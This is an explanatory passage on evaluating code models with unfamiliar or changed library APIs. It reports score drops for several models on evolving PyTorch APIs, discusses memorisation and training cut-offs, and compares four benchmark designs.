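The individual results vary more than this suggests. The table shows how many points lower each model scored on evolving PyTorch APIs than on stable ones.

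| Model | Completing real code with a description | Naming a function from its description | Recalling a signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.9 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.7 | 28.8 | 20.9 |

The drop is much smaller on real code for all four models, and GPT-5.5's is too small to distinguish from zero. Memorised files could produce this pattern, because they would help with a changed API only when the model saw the surrounding code. However, the surrounding code also gives clues to a model that has never seen the file. The APIs in this task may also be better known, since the task includes only those that appear in the collected GitHub projects. It covers 30% of PyTorch's APIs, compared with 46% and 67% for the other two.

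Cipollone and colleagues also checked whether the models did worse on recent releases only because their training had ended too early. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have training cut-offs later than every release in the benchmark, but they still did worse on evolving APIs, and the gap was larger for newer releases. This is consistent with their explanation that models had seen less code for newer versions.

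If they are right, what models remember about these libraries affects the scores, even if the models have not memorised the test files. A tester could check for memorised files by writing new programs of similar difficulty that use the same APIs and versions. If the models scored higher on the GitHub files than on the new programs, memorised files would be a likely reason.

The result also matters for tests on new libraries. A library released shortly before a model's training cut-off is still unfamiliar to the model, because programmers need time to write code that uses it.

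### How the four designs compare

| Design | What the model may still know | Realism | Cost | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project-specific functions | naming habits, and the project itself if it is public | high | low for public projects, but private code requires access | later models may train on the project |
| Renamed libraries | the order of arguments and the usual sequence of calls | low | low once a program does the renaming | published names leak, but are easy to replace |
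| New libraries | older libraries with a similar design | high | high if people write the tasks | later models learn the library |
| Changed APIs | most of the library, including outdated versions | high for projects that upgrade or use old versions | high at first, then mostly automatic | testers can add new releases |

New libraries come closest to the situation a company would face with a private library. The tester should supply documentation, as the company would, and check how closely the library resembles older ones. Ndonnx would be a poor stand-in for a private library with an unusual design, because so much of it looks like NumPy.

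Project-specific functions are better for testing an assistant that works inside an existing code base. The tester needs to decide whether finding the right function is part of the task. If it is, the model should be able to search the project. If the test is only meant to measure how well the model uses a function, the prompt should include the function's definition.

Renaming is most useful for comparing a model's performance with and without familiar names, because the task stays the same. Results on renamed libraries are a poor guide to performance on a private library, whose structure may also be unfamiliar. Changed APIs can test whether a model follows current documentation when it conflicts with what the model has memorised.

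As with popularity filters, updating these tests makes scores from different years hard to compare. NovelAPIBench has this problem even among models tested at the same time, because each model has its own set of tasks. Liu and colleagues therefore compare models on the 1,405 tasks that all six sets share. Adding a model could shrink this shared set, which includes only tasks that no model solved without documentation.
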